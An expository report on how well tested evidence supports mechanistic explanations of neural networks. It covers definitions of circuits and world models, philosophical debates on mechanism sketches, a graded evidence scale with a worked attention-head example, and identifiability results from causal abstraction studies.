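# How well tested detail supports mechanistic explanations of neural networks

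## What it means to say a network contains a circuit or a world model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing its parts and how they work together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can follow. Papers in the field report that a network contains a "circuit" for some task, a "feature" for some concept or a "world model" of a board game, but these claims vary widely in how thoroughly they have been tested. Some are based on experiments on every named part, while others are based on a suggestive pattern and the expectation that somebody will fill in the details later.

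### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, after which the weights stay fixed. An activation is the number or vector (a list of numbers) that a part of the network outputs on one particular input, so it changes with the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input x as the activation a⁽⁰⁾ and the computation of each later layer as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with the last activation as the output.

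Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the calculation as a series of additions to that vector. The residual stream is the running total at each token's position, made up of the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on each position separately. Attention layers have several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher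 logit is more probable as the next token.

An attention head does two separable things. One set of its weights, the QK matrix, determines how much attention Aᵢⱼ position i pays to each position j up to and including itself. Another set, the OV matrix M, determines what the head adds to the residual stream as a result. With xⱼ for the residual stream at position j, the output at position i is

hᵢ = M · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

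Where an attention head gets information is independent of what it does with that information, and a claim such as "this head copies names" is about both.

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat its whole calculation, so a complete low-level description of the network always exists, whereas neuroscientists have no such description of a brain. But this description doesn't show which components take on which roles. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that programmers specify a network's architecture, while training produces this functional organisation. Programmers usually don't anticipate the roles that result. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests gave no warning of this mistake. It became easy to explain after researchers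 found that some neurons in CLIP are sensitive to both images and text, which the weights had contained only in a form nobody could use.

A description of a network's parts and their roles can also be false even when the underlying arithmetic is correct. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that correctly predicts every next board state in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. An observer who saw only its answers might well conclude that the program contains the rules of the game, but it doesn't.

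The three nouns in such claims need definitions before anyone can test the claims. A feature is a property of the input that researchers say a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers also use "feature" for the neuron or direction itself. Philosophers call the property the content of the representation and the neuron or direction its vehicle, and it is possible to know a lot about one and very little about the other.

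A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is proposed to carry out a given task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka represent the network as a graph G = (V, E), with neurons V and weighted connections E, and a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E. Any selection of neurons and connections between them forms a subgraph, so the only empirical claim is that the subgraph carries out the task.

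"World model" has a strong and a weak sense. *World Models* (2026), a survey, uses the strong one: an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the changes depend on an agent's actions. Li and colleagues ask only that the network represent the current state of the world. They cut the network in two, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, with activations Z at the cut, and write α for whatever process turns the world W into input data. Z then contains a world model M if some simple function g, a linear one for instance, reads M off the activations and the result agrees with a simple description φ of the world:

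g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g must be simple, because otherwise every network that preserved the information in its input would qualify. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input data, "emergent" if none computes it from the output, and "causal" if M affects some aspect of the network's output. The last condition can fail even when the others hold, since the later layers may depend only on activations unrelated to M. In this report, "world model" means an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the data describe, which the network uses to produce its outputs.

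### Mechanisms, sketches and filler terms

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organised. Philosophers of biology defined mechanisms well before anyone applied the word to language models. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines them as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most commonly cited characterisations, and Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability research aims at explanations of this kind. At a synapse, for example, one neuron releases molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on a second neuron, which changes the second neuron's voltage. The molecules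 and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. If a diagram shows the mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can describe the activity an arrow stands for.

Every mechanistic explanation stops at some lowest level, and Machamer and colleagues call this bottoming out. Molecular biologists, for example, stop at molecules and chemical bonds and leave the quantum level to others. Biologists often don't know the lowest level of the mechanism they are studying. Researchers studying a neural network have its lowest level, the weights and sums, from the start, but they lack an account of how those sums make up the named parts that supposedly consist of them.

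A mechanism sketch is a mechanistic explanation with gaps, where nobody has yet identified or tested some of the named parts or steps. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the energy supply and the site of assembly, but no step for putting the amino acids in the right order. The physicist George Gamow supplied one in 1954. He suggested that amino acids drop into differently shaped holes along the DNA molecule, and James Watson proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The idea was wrong, even though it was intelligible and its parts and activities would have done the job. The RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble their proteins, turned out to be much the same from species to species, so its holes were unlikely to be able to order such different proteins.

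Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* calls accounts like Gamow's how-possibly models. They describe parts that would produce the behaviour if they existed and worked as stated, while a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. Craver's main case is the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict the pulse's form, threshold and velocity. They warned that very different equations would probably have predicted the data as well, and that their success was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind, in which small particles move within the cell membrane and change how much sodium it lets through. Researchers later identified the mechanism by isolating the protein channels that control the sodium flow, sequencing them and working out how they open and close. Similarly, an algorithm that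 matches a network's outputs is a how-possibly model until somebody has found the algorithm's steps inside the network.

Craver worries more about gaps hidden by filler terms than about gaps that a diagram marks with a question mark or an empty box, which are easy to see. Filler terms, such as "encode", "process", "represent" and even "cause", name an activity without specifying what it is. For example, "the middle layers process the grammar of the sentence" names a job but leaves open which heads or neurons do it, and by what operation. "Represents" is worse, because it can mean that a researcher is able to decode a property from the activations, or that later layers depend on it, and those are different discoveries. Such words are harmless when they abbreviate known details, as "transcription" does in molecular biology for a series of steps that biologists can list on request. A reader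 of a paper on neural networks can likewise check whether its results allow the verb to be replaced with a part and an operation.

A claim that a network contains a circuit or a world model is promissory if its proponents expect to find the supporting low-level detail later but have not yet shown it. Some promissory claims are later confirmed, as the existence of ion channels was. In the late 1960s, senior scientists at Biophysical Society meetings would ask any speaker who used the word "channel" to declare first that it carried no mechanistic implications. Gamow's proposal that amino acids fit into holes in DNA was about as plausible in its day, but it was wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much low-level detail an explanation needs, but its proponents' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have that detail.

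Ion channels count as real parts of a mechanism because they meet Craver's criteria. A real part has a stable set of properties, several independent methods can detect it, and researchers can use it to change other things. It also exists under the conditions in which the behaviour normally occurs, and it is relevant to that behaviour. Craver says a good account should also cover how the parts are arranged, when they act, and when the behaviour fails. All of this applies to neural networks, where experiments are far easier to run.

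### Six levels of support

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of experiment. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's activations, without changing those activations. The other two methods intervene on the network. In ablation, researchers remove a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another and measure how the output changes.

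The scale below grades how far researchers have tested a claim. It is this report's own and is not a standard in the field.

| Level | What researchers have shown | A result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A label fits the examples on which the part is most active | The part is just as active on new inputs that lack the property |
| 2 | A probe recovers the property from the part's activations, and does so better than on an untrained network | The same kind of probe does equally well on a network with random weights |
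| 3 | Changing the part changes the output in the predicted direction | The output stays the same when researchers ablate or patch the part |
| 4 | The named parts produce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and the network fails without them | The network keeps the behaviour after researchers ablate all the named parts |
| 5 | Each step of the stated algorithm has passed an intervention test of its own | A change to one intermediate value moves the output in a way the algorithm does not predict |
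| 6 | A calculation from the weights yields the behaviour over a stated range of inputs | The network departs from the calculated behaviour on an input in that range |

A claim at a low level may still be true, but many rival claims would have passed the same tests. A level holds only for the inputs that researchers tried. A claim can also skip a level, for instance when researchers calculate what a head does from its weights without checking whether the behaviour depends on that head. The missing level is then worth reporting alongside the highest one.

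Joshi and colleagues make similar distinctions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The bottom rung is about whether A correlates with B, the middle rung is about whether changing A changes B, and the top rung is about whether changing A would have changed B on a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their running example is refusal, a language model's habit of declining harmful requests. Suppose a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. Refusal is then decodable at that layer, but the layer need not compute it, since something in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. If researchers then change those activations and the model starts to refuse, they have shown an effect under the conditions they tested, but they have not proved that they found *the* refusal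 mechanism. Levels 1 and 2 of the scale belong on the bottom rung, and levels 3 to 5 involve interventions, with progressively more specific predictions. Level 6 adds a derivation, for which the ladder has no separate rung.

Claims about world models fit on the same scale. If a simple function can compute the state of the world from the activations, the claim is at level 2, and Li and colleagues' "learned" condition adds a comparison with the raw input. Their "causal" condition is level 3. They illustrate it with a network that an earlier team had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced negative text when the team fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron affected the tone but could not determine the next character by itself. A world model that determines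 the whole output would satisfy the first half of level 4, and Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find one inside ChatGPT.

### One claim at six levels

One might claim that head 9 of a hypothetical transformer copies names. This means that when the next token should be a name, the head attends to a name earlier in the text, and its output raises that name's logit. Researchers have reported real heads of roughly this kind in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The numbers below are also invented.

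At level 1, a researcher collects the hundred passages in which head 9's attention is most concentrated and finds that in ninety of them it falls on a name. The label "capitalised words" would fit most of the same passages, so the next step is to test text containing "Monday" or "Paris". If the attention falls on those words just as readily, the label "name" is wrong.

For level 2, a researcher trains a linear probe on the head's output to identify which of twenty names appeared earlier. The probe is right 90% of the time on new texts, against 5% for guessing. But it may also do well on an untrained copy of the network, because a head with random weights still passes on a scrambled mixture of the earlier embeddings, which a linear probe may be able to unscramble. Only the gain in accuracy over that copy is evidence about the effect of training.

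Level 3 needs an intervention. The researcher runs the model on "Maria opened the door. The guests thanked" and again with "Peter" in place of "Maria", then copies head 9's output from the first run into the second. The logit of "Maria" should rise relative to that of "Peter". The test compares the two names because a head that raised the logits of all names equally would also change the output, without copying anything. Ablating the head by setting its output to zero may put the network into a state that no real text produces, which would count against the result under Craver's condition about normal circumstances. Replacing the output with its average over other texts usually disturbs the network less.

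Something earlier in the network presumably directs head 9's attention to names. Suppose the researcher proposes that head 4 does this by adding a signal to the residual stream at every name. The claim is now about a circuit of two heads, and level 4 requires two tests. The right name should still get the highest logit when every other head and MLP layer is ablated, but not when only heads 4 and 9 are ablated. If it still gets the highest logit in the second test, other parts of the network can do the same job, and the circuit is at best one of several mechanisms that can produce the right name.

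At level 5 the researcher tests the algorithm itself, which has three steps: head 4 marks the names, head 9 attends to a marked position, and head 9 raises the logit of the name there. The researcher can shift head 4's signal from "Maria" to "door" and check that head 9's attention moves with it. In a text with two names, the researcher can also force head 9's attention from one name to the other, and head 9 should then raise the second name's logit instead of the first's. If it does not, the third step is false, even though every result from levels 3 and 4 still stands.

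Level 6 is again about the weights. For transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues showed that multiplying a head's matrices with the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score for each pair of tokens. The OV table gives the effect of attending to a token on every logit. If head 9 copies names, the QK table should give names higher scores, and the OV table's entry from "Maria" to "Maria" should be large and positive, as should the matching entry for every other name. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of notes on the paper, explains a shortcut that uses eigenvalues. If the OV table maps some weighted combination of tokens v to λv, with λ positive, then attending to those tokens raises their own logits in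 the same proportions, which amounts to copying. However, eigenvalues describe the table as a whole, so one still has to check the entries for names. If attending to "Maria" raises the logit for "she" more than the logit for "Maria", the claim that head 9 copies names fails at this level.

Even then, the calculation covers only a very small model. In a deeper model, head 9's input contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so the derivation has to include head 4 and any MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis, reported much less success in understanding them, and called this a major weakness of their work.

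## Arguments over how much low-level detail an explanation needs

Very few claims about neural networks come with a derivation from the weights like the one for head 9. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a similar lack of detail makes psychological explanations incomplete. Psychologists explained memory and language in terms of mental processes long before anyone could say which brain cells carried them out.

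### The case for finding the parts

A functional analysis explains an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. A network might add two numbers, for instance, by adding the digits in each column and carrying a one where necessary. Piccinini and Craver argued in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that an analysis of this kind is a mechanism sketch until somebody finds the parts that do each job. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

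1. An explanation of a behaviour has to describe what actually produces it.
2. Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, so a functional analysis can fit the behaviour and still be false.
3. Each process needs parts with particular abilities. The column method needs something that holds the carried digit until the next column, whereas a network that has memorised every sum needs nothing of the sort.
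4. A functional analysis therefore becomes a full explanation only when researchers find those parts in the system.

A model's behaviour can help distinguish between rival explanations of how it works. Williams and colleagues recommend studying its mistakes and edge cases for signs of a specific algorithm. A network that has memorised its sums should fail on unfamiliar numbers of every kind, while one that carries digits might fail mainly on sums with long chains of carries. But this only rules out explanations that somebody has thought of. Williams and colleagues treat behavioural evidence as a guide in the search for mechanisms and don't suggest that it could replace the search.

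### Defences of higher-level explanation

The best-known argument on the other side is in Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974). Gresham's law in economics is that bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins that contain less silver and hoard the rest. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of shell beads, banknotes or signatures on cheques, which have nothing in common that would interest a physicist. No law of physics therefore corresponds to Gresham's law, yet economists can explain events with it. Similarly, two networks with different weights may run the same algorithm in different neurons, and an explanation in terms of the algorithm would cover both.

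Fodor's argument is about generalisations over many systems, though, and most circuit claims are about one. Gresham's law applies to a particular market only if people there use something as money, which an economist can check. Similarly, if a network carries digits, something in it must hold the carried digit, even if a different group of neurons does so in another network. Fodor's argument gives researchers a reason not to expect the same parts in every network, but they still have to look for the parts in the network they are explaining.

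The main example in Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), the Game of Life, is closer to neural networks because anyone can compute its lowest level exactly. The game is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Five cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that the glider will be 100 cells away after 400 steps without computing any cells, if nothing is in its way. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if the data has a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list, whether or not anyone has found it. The description may contain errors, and he allowed that two descriptions with different errors might both be legitimate.

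By this standard algorithms and features can be as real as neurons, but it matters which data the pattern is in. The behaviour of the tic-tac-toe program with the lookup table has a real pattern, although the program contains no rules. A glider, by contrast, is a pattern in the cells themselves. A circuit would likewise be a pattern in the network's weights and activations, and predicting the network's outputs, however accurately, cannot establish that such a pattern exists.

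Levy and Bechtel, who are themselves mechanists, defended abstraction in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013). Biologists who study how genes switch each other on have found small wiring patterns, called network motifs, that recur in many organisms. In one of them, X activates Y, and Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. Since Y takes time to build up, a brief burst of X ends before Z can switch on, so the circuit responds only to lasting signals. The wiring and the delay explain this behaviour, and the explanation is complete without the chemistry of X, Y and Z.

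Craver agrees with much of this. He and David Kaplan argued in 2020 that an explanation should include only the details that make a difference to the behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about how to tell whether a detail is missing because it doesn't matter or because nobody knows it. A written explanation looks the same in both cases, but experiments can distinguish them. Suppose a researcher describes head 9 only as attending to a name, leaving out its exact attention scores. The researcher can replace those scores with simplified ones that put all the attention on the name, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. If it does, the omission is a justified abstraction, at least for the texts tested.

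### Promissory materialism and research bets

The philosopher Karl Popper coined the phrase "promissory materialism" in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. He was criticizing philosophers who admitted that brain science could not yet replace talk of pains and beliefs but were confident that it eventually would. Popper objected that this was a prophecy about future research, and that it gave no support to materialism because nobody could test it at the time. He believed that mind and brain are distinct and interact, a view most philosophers reject, but his objection does not depend on it.

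Scientists have to pursue results they can't be sure of getting. This is legitimate if they say what would count as failure and don't meanwhile draw conclusions that depend on success. Hodgkin and Huxley met the second condition when they warned readers not to take the success of their equations as evidence for the mechanism they favoured. A company would fail it if it mapped a tenth of a model's circuits, found none for deceiving users and announced that the model had none, because the announcement would depend on what the company expected to find in the other nine tenths.

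A bet also stops being legitimate if its backers can adjust it to survive any result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are "hard to vary" into a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the data researchers fitted it to, and k(E) is a measure of its complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Suppose head 9 turns out to attend to weekdays as well as names. Adding "and weekdays" to the claim makes it two words longer but improves its fit to every passage that mentions a weekday, so the edit is worth making. But if the remaining exceptions have nothing in common and each needs its own clause, the added length can cancel the gain in fit, and the explanation is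 becoming a list of exceptions. A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because the score uses only data researchers already have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a separate measure, fruitfulness, for the probability an explanation gives to new data.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a valid explanation to be about the network itself, excluding the surrounding software that samples its outputs or gives it tools. The explanation must also refer to things that exist in the network, make predictions that could fail, and trace a continuous causal chain from input to output "without any unexplained gaps". Most published circuits would not meet the last condition, and a mechanism sketch fails it by definition.

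They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values sᵢ match the network's activations xᵢ at every layer i, over a stated range of inputs. The second kind presupposes that the network contains something for the explanation to match. They argue that it does, because a network that performs well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and those regularities must take the form of internal structure. On their account, interpretability researchers are trying to recover the ideal description of that structure.

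The argument makes it plausible that there is something to find, but not that people could understand it. A complete list of weights and sums would match every activation perfectly without helping its readers understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this, and they call any concept that a network relies on and humans cannot grasp an "alien concept". If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, the search for explanations will fail. They call the assumption that networks do not rely heavily on such concepts the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence such as a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most".

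Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for the truth of either form. By Popper's standard their promise is more honest than most, because they label it a conjecture and advise researchers to reconsider their plans if someone refutes the weak form. But nobody could refute the weak form at present, because both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define, and the weak form also needs a measure of what counts as most of a network's behaviour. Dennett's criterion illustrates the difficulty, since it allows a pattern to be real even if no human ever manages to describe it.

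Kästner and Crook are optimistic too, but they argue from experience. Biologists have repeatedly invented concepts for unfamiliar systems, and Kästner and Crook see no sign that trained networks are beyond this approach. Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and his team studied a circuit that detects curves. The circuit covers five layers and more than 50,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). According to the team, its early neurons detect simple stripes, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. The team checked that the curve neurons respond to curves of any colour or fill, which is evidence against the rival idea that they detect a few particular curved objects. The team then set the weights of an artificial version by hand according to their description, and its responses were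 very similar to the original's. This shows that people can understand one substantial piece of one network, but not how much of a large language model consists of such pieces. Kästner and Crook say that only further attempts can settle how far networks can be divided into separate components.

Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. In biology, one explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains how the opening and closing of ion channels produces it. Both levels are equally mechanistic, and researchers choose between them according to what they want to explain or control. The same may hold for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a network's activations as a few active features out of a large set. Depending on the settings, they produce a few broad features or many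 narrow ones. A pluralist can accept both lists for different purposes, though researchers who expect one true list see the disagreement as a failure. Williams and colleagues still want to judge each division by how well it supports prediction and intervention, so a claim about a large, diffuse component needs tests on that component, just as a claim about a single neuron needs tests on that neuron.

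### The argument from complexity

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a trained network has any explanation short enough to be useful. A few pages of code can serve as a recipe for the network, specifying its architecture, training goal and learning rule. The trained weights contain a great deal of information absorbed from the data, and there is no reason to expect all of it to fit into a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording proposed understanding networks through the recipe instead. The recipe explains why training works, but it leaves out facts about the trained network. For example, CLIP's recipe did not explain the model's mistake with the labelled apple.

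Hendrycks and Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and that scientists don't explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They also expect any short explanation to omit rare cases, where dangerous failures tend to occur. In their view, the field has produced almost nothing of lasting use in over a decade. As one example, they cite DeepMind researchers who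 spent months finding the components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The comparison of sizes is a stronger argument against a one-page summary of a whole model, which few researchers expect to write, than against explanations of particular abilities. A description of how a model retrieves facts doesn't have to list the facts, and the description of the curve circuit was short enough for Olah's team to build a working substitute from it. Kästner and Crook had already made a similar reply in 2024. They argued that patterns recur within a network, so researchers don't have to examine every parameter, and that many purposes don't require an explanation at that level. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. An explanation that is accurate on average over ordinary inputs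 may be wrong about the input that matters, and only tests on unusual inputs can show whether it is.

Williams and colleagues reply to the charge of reductionism in a footnote. They say that mechanisms exist at many levels, so looking for them doesn't commit anyone to starting at the lowest one. This answers the philosophical objection but not the complaint about results. It also weakens the contrast between mechanistic interpretability and representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, and Kästner and Crook count it as a form of mechanistic interpretability.

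In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) answer a related objection, that low-level theories are too fine-grained to capture what matters about a model's behaviour. They compare the mathematical theory of training to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They think each field needs the others, and that interpretability connects the other two. Interpretability remains largely qualitative, they say, because functions that are meaningful to humans are hard to write as equations. For example, nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs in a photograph, so engineers train networks to do it.

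### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Part of this dispute is over what "mechanistic" means. Hendrycks and Hiscott include saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision, among the failures of mechanistic interpretability. But Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish his team's work on circuits from saliency maps, which other researchers were already criticising. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Olah and several colleagues then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned from images to language. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, using probes, attention patterns and experiments on single neurons. The newcomers formed a separate community, often without engaging with this earlier work, and "mechanistic" came to have four meanings.

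| Meaning | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | A probe with no intervention |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's weights or activations | A test of inputs and outputs alone |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that grew up around Olah's term | The same experiment by an outsider |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI | Nothing within the field |

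Someone who reads "mechanistic" in a title therefore learns little about the evidence. Under the broad technical meaning, a paper with a level 1 result can be called mechanistic. A few researchers want a definition even stricter than the narrow technical one. Their definition would require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude much of the field's early work, including work on the induction heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some of these heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to the token after it. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern, and how attending to earlier "B"s leads it to predict another.

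Simon and colleagues note that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They instead list three working assumptions: activations encode the variables of a computation, layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can understand to some degree. The last is a mild version of explanatory optimism, so many researchers rely on that conjecture without stating it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focus on how observations support a claim about a mechanism, and propose five principles for drawing such inferences.

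The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds assumptions about networks into its definition of a mechanistic explanation. It requires a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. All four are standards for the explanation, but localisation and compositionality are also claims about the network, and Simon and colleagues list both among the assumptions that a theory of training should examine. Under this definition, a computation spread evenly over all of a network's parts would have no mechanistic explanation, however well somebody understood it.

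## Formal results on whether evidence can single out one mechanism

Even when researchers agree on what a mechanistic explanation is, their experiments might support a different explanation equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every alternative. Several teams have studied identifiability, either with proofs or with networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Most of their results are negative, and they concern tests at levels 4 and 5 of the scale, which are about the strongest that anyone can run on a language model.

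### Causal abstraction

Much of this work relies on causal abstraction, a formal relation in which interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a common language for activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods. A test of the relation has four steps:

1. The researcher writes the algorithm as a graph of variables, in which each variable is a function of earlier ones.
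2. The researcher proposes a map τ from the network's activations to these variables. For each variable V, τ picks out a group of neurons and specifies which of their activations stand for which value of V.
3. The researcher patches that group's activations from a run on one input, x′, into a run on another input, x, and likewise gives V its value from x′ while the algorithm runs on x. This is an interchange intervention.
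4. The researcher compares the two outputs and repeats the procedure for other pairs of inputs.

The algorithm therefore predicts the exact result of every patch. Let A_V(x, x′) be the algorithm's output on x when V has its value from x′, and N_V(x, x′) the network's output after the matching intervention. With n possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA(V) = (1/n²) Σₓ Σₓ′ [A_V(x, x′) = N_V(x, x′)]

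where the square bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. An IIA of 1 for every variable means that the algorithm predicted every intervention correctly. Large networks have too many pairs of inputs to try them all, so researchers use a random sample.

The logical function XOR shows what these interventions add. It outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. The "not-both" algorithm computes XOR by finding p = (a or b) and q = (a and b), then outputting "p and not q". The "either-way" algorithm computes it by finding r = (a and not b) and t = (b and not a), then outputting "r or t".

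| a, b | p | q | r | t | Output of both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms agree on all four possible inputs, so input-output data can't distinguish them. Suppose that a network has two hidden neurons, and that one researcher believes the first neuron holds p while another believes it holds r. They can settle this with one intervention, running the network on (0, 1) but giving the first neuron its activation from (0, 0). If the neuron holds p, then p drops from 1 to 0 and the output becomes 0. If it holds r, the output stays at 1, because r is 0 on both inputs.

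A wrong hypothesis can still score well above zero. If the first neuron holds p, the researcher who believes in r correctly predicts 10 of the 16 possible interventions, for an IIA of 0.625. Four of those ten are trivial cases in which x and x′ are the same input.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also encode other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* for such cases. The researcher multiplies a layer's activations h by a matrix R that rotates them into new coordinates, z = Rh, and assigns some of the coordinates to each variable. The remaining coordinates are for activity irrelevant to the behaviour (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). An interchange intervention replaces only the assigned coordinates,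 and the inverse rotation then turns the result back into activations. Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, so that the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version the researcher chooses the number of assigned coordinates by hand, but a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

The original paper reported perfect alignments on two tasks, deciding whether two things are equal and deciding whether one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog" (lexical entailment). But the coordinates for entailment consisted of smaller parts that encoded the identity of each word. So despite the perfect alignment, the network may have stored the two words at that point without having computed a separate value for entailment.

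### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations in the two orders that researchers normally follow, starting either with circuits or with algorithms.

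For the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly. They then listed all the ways of interpreting each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. For the algorithm-first search, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

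When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

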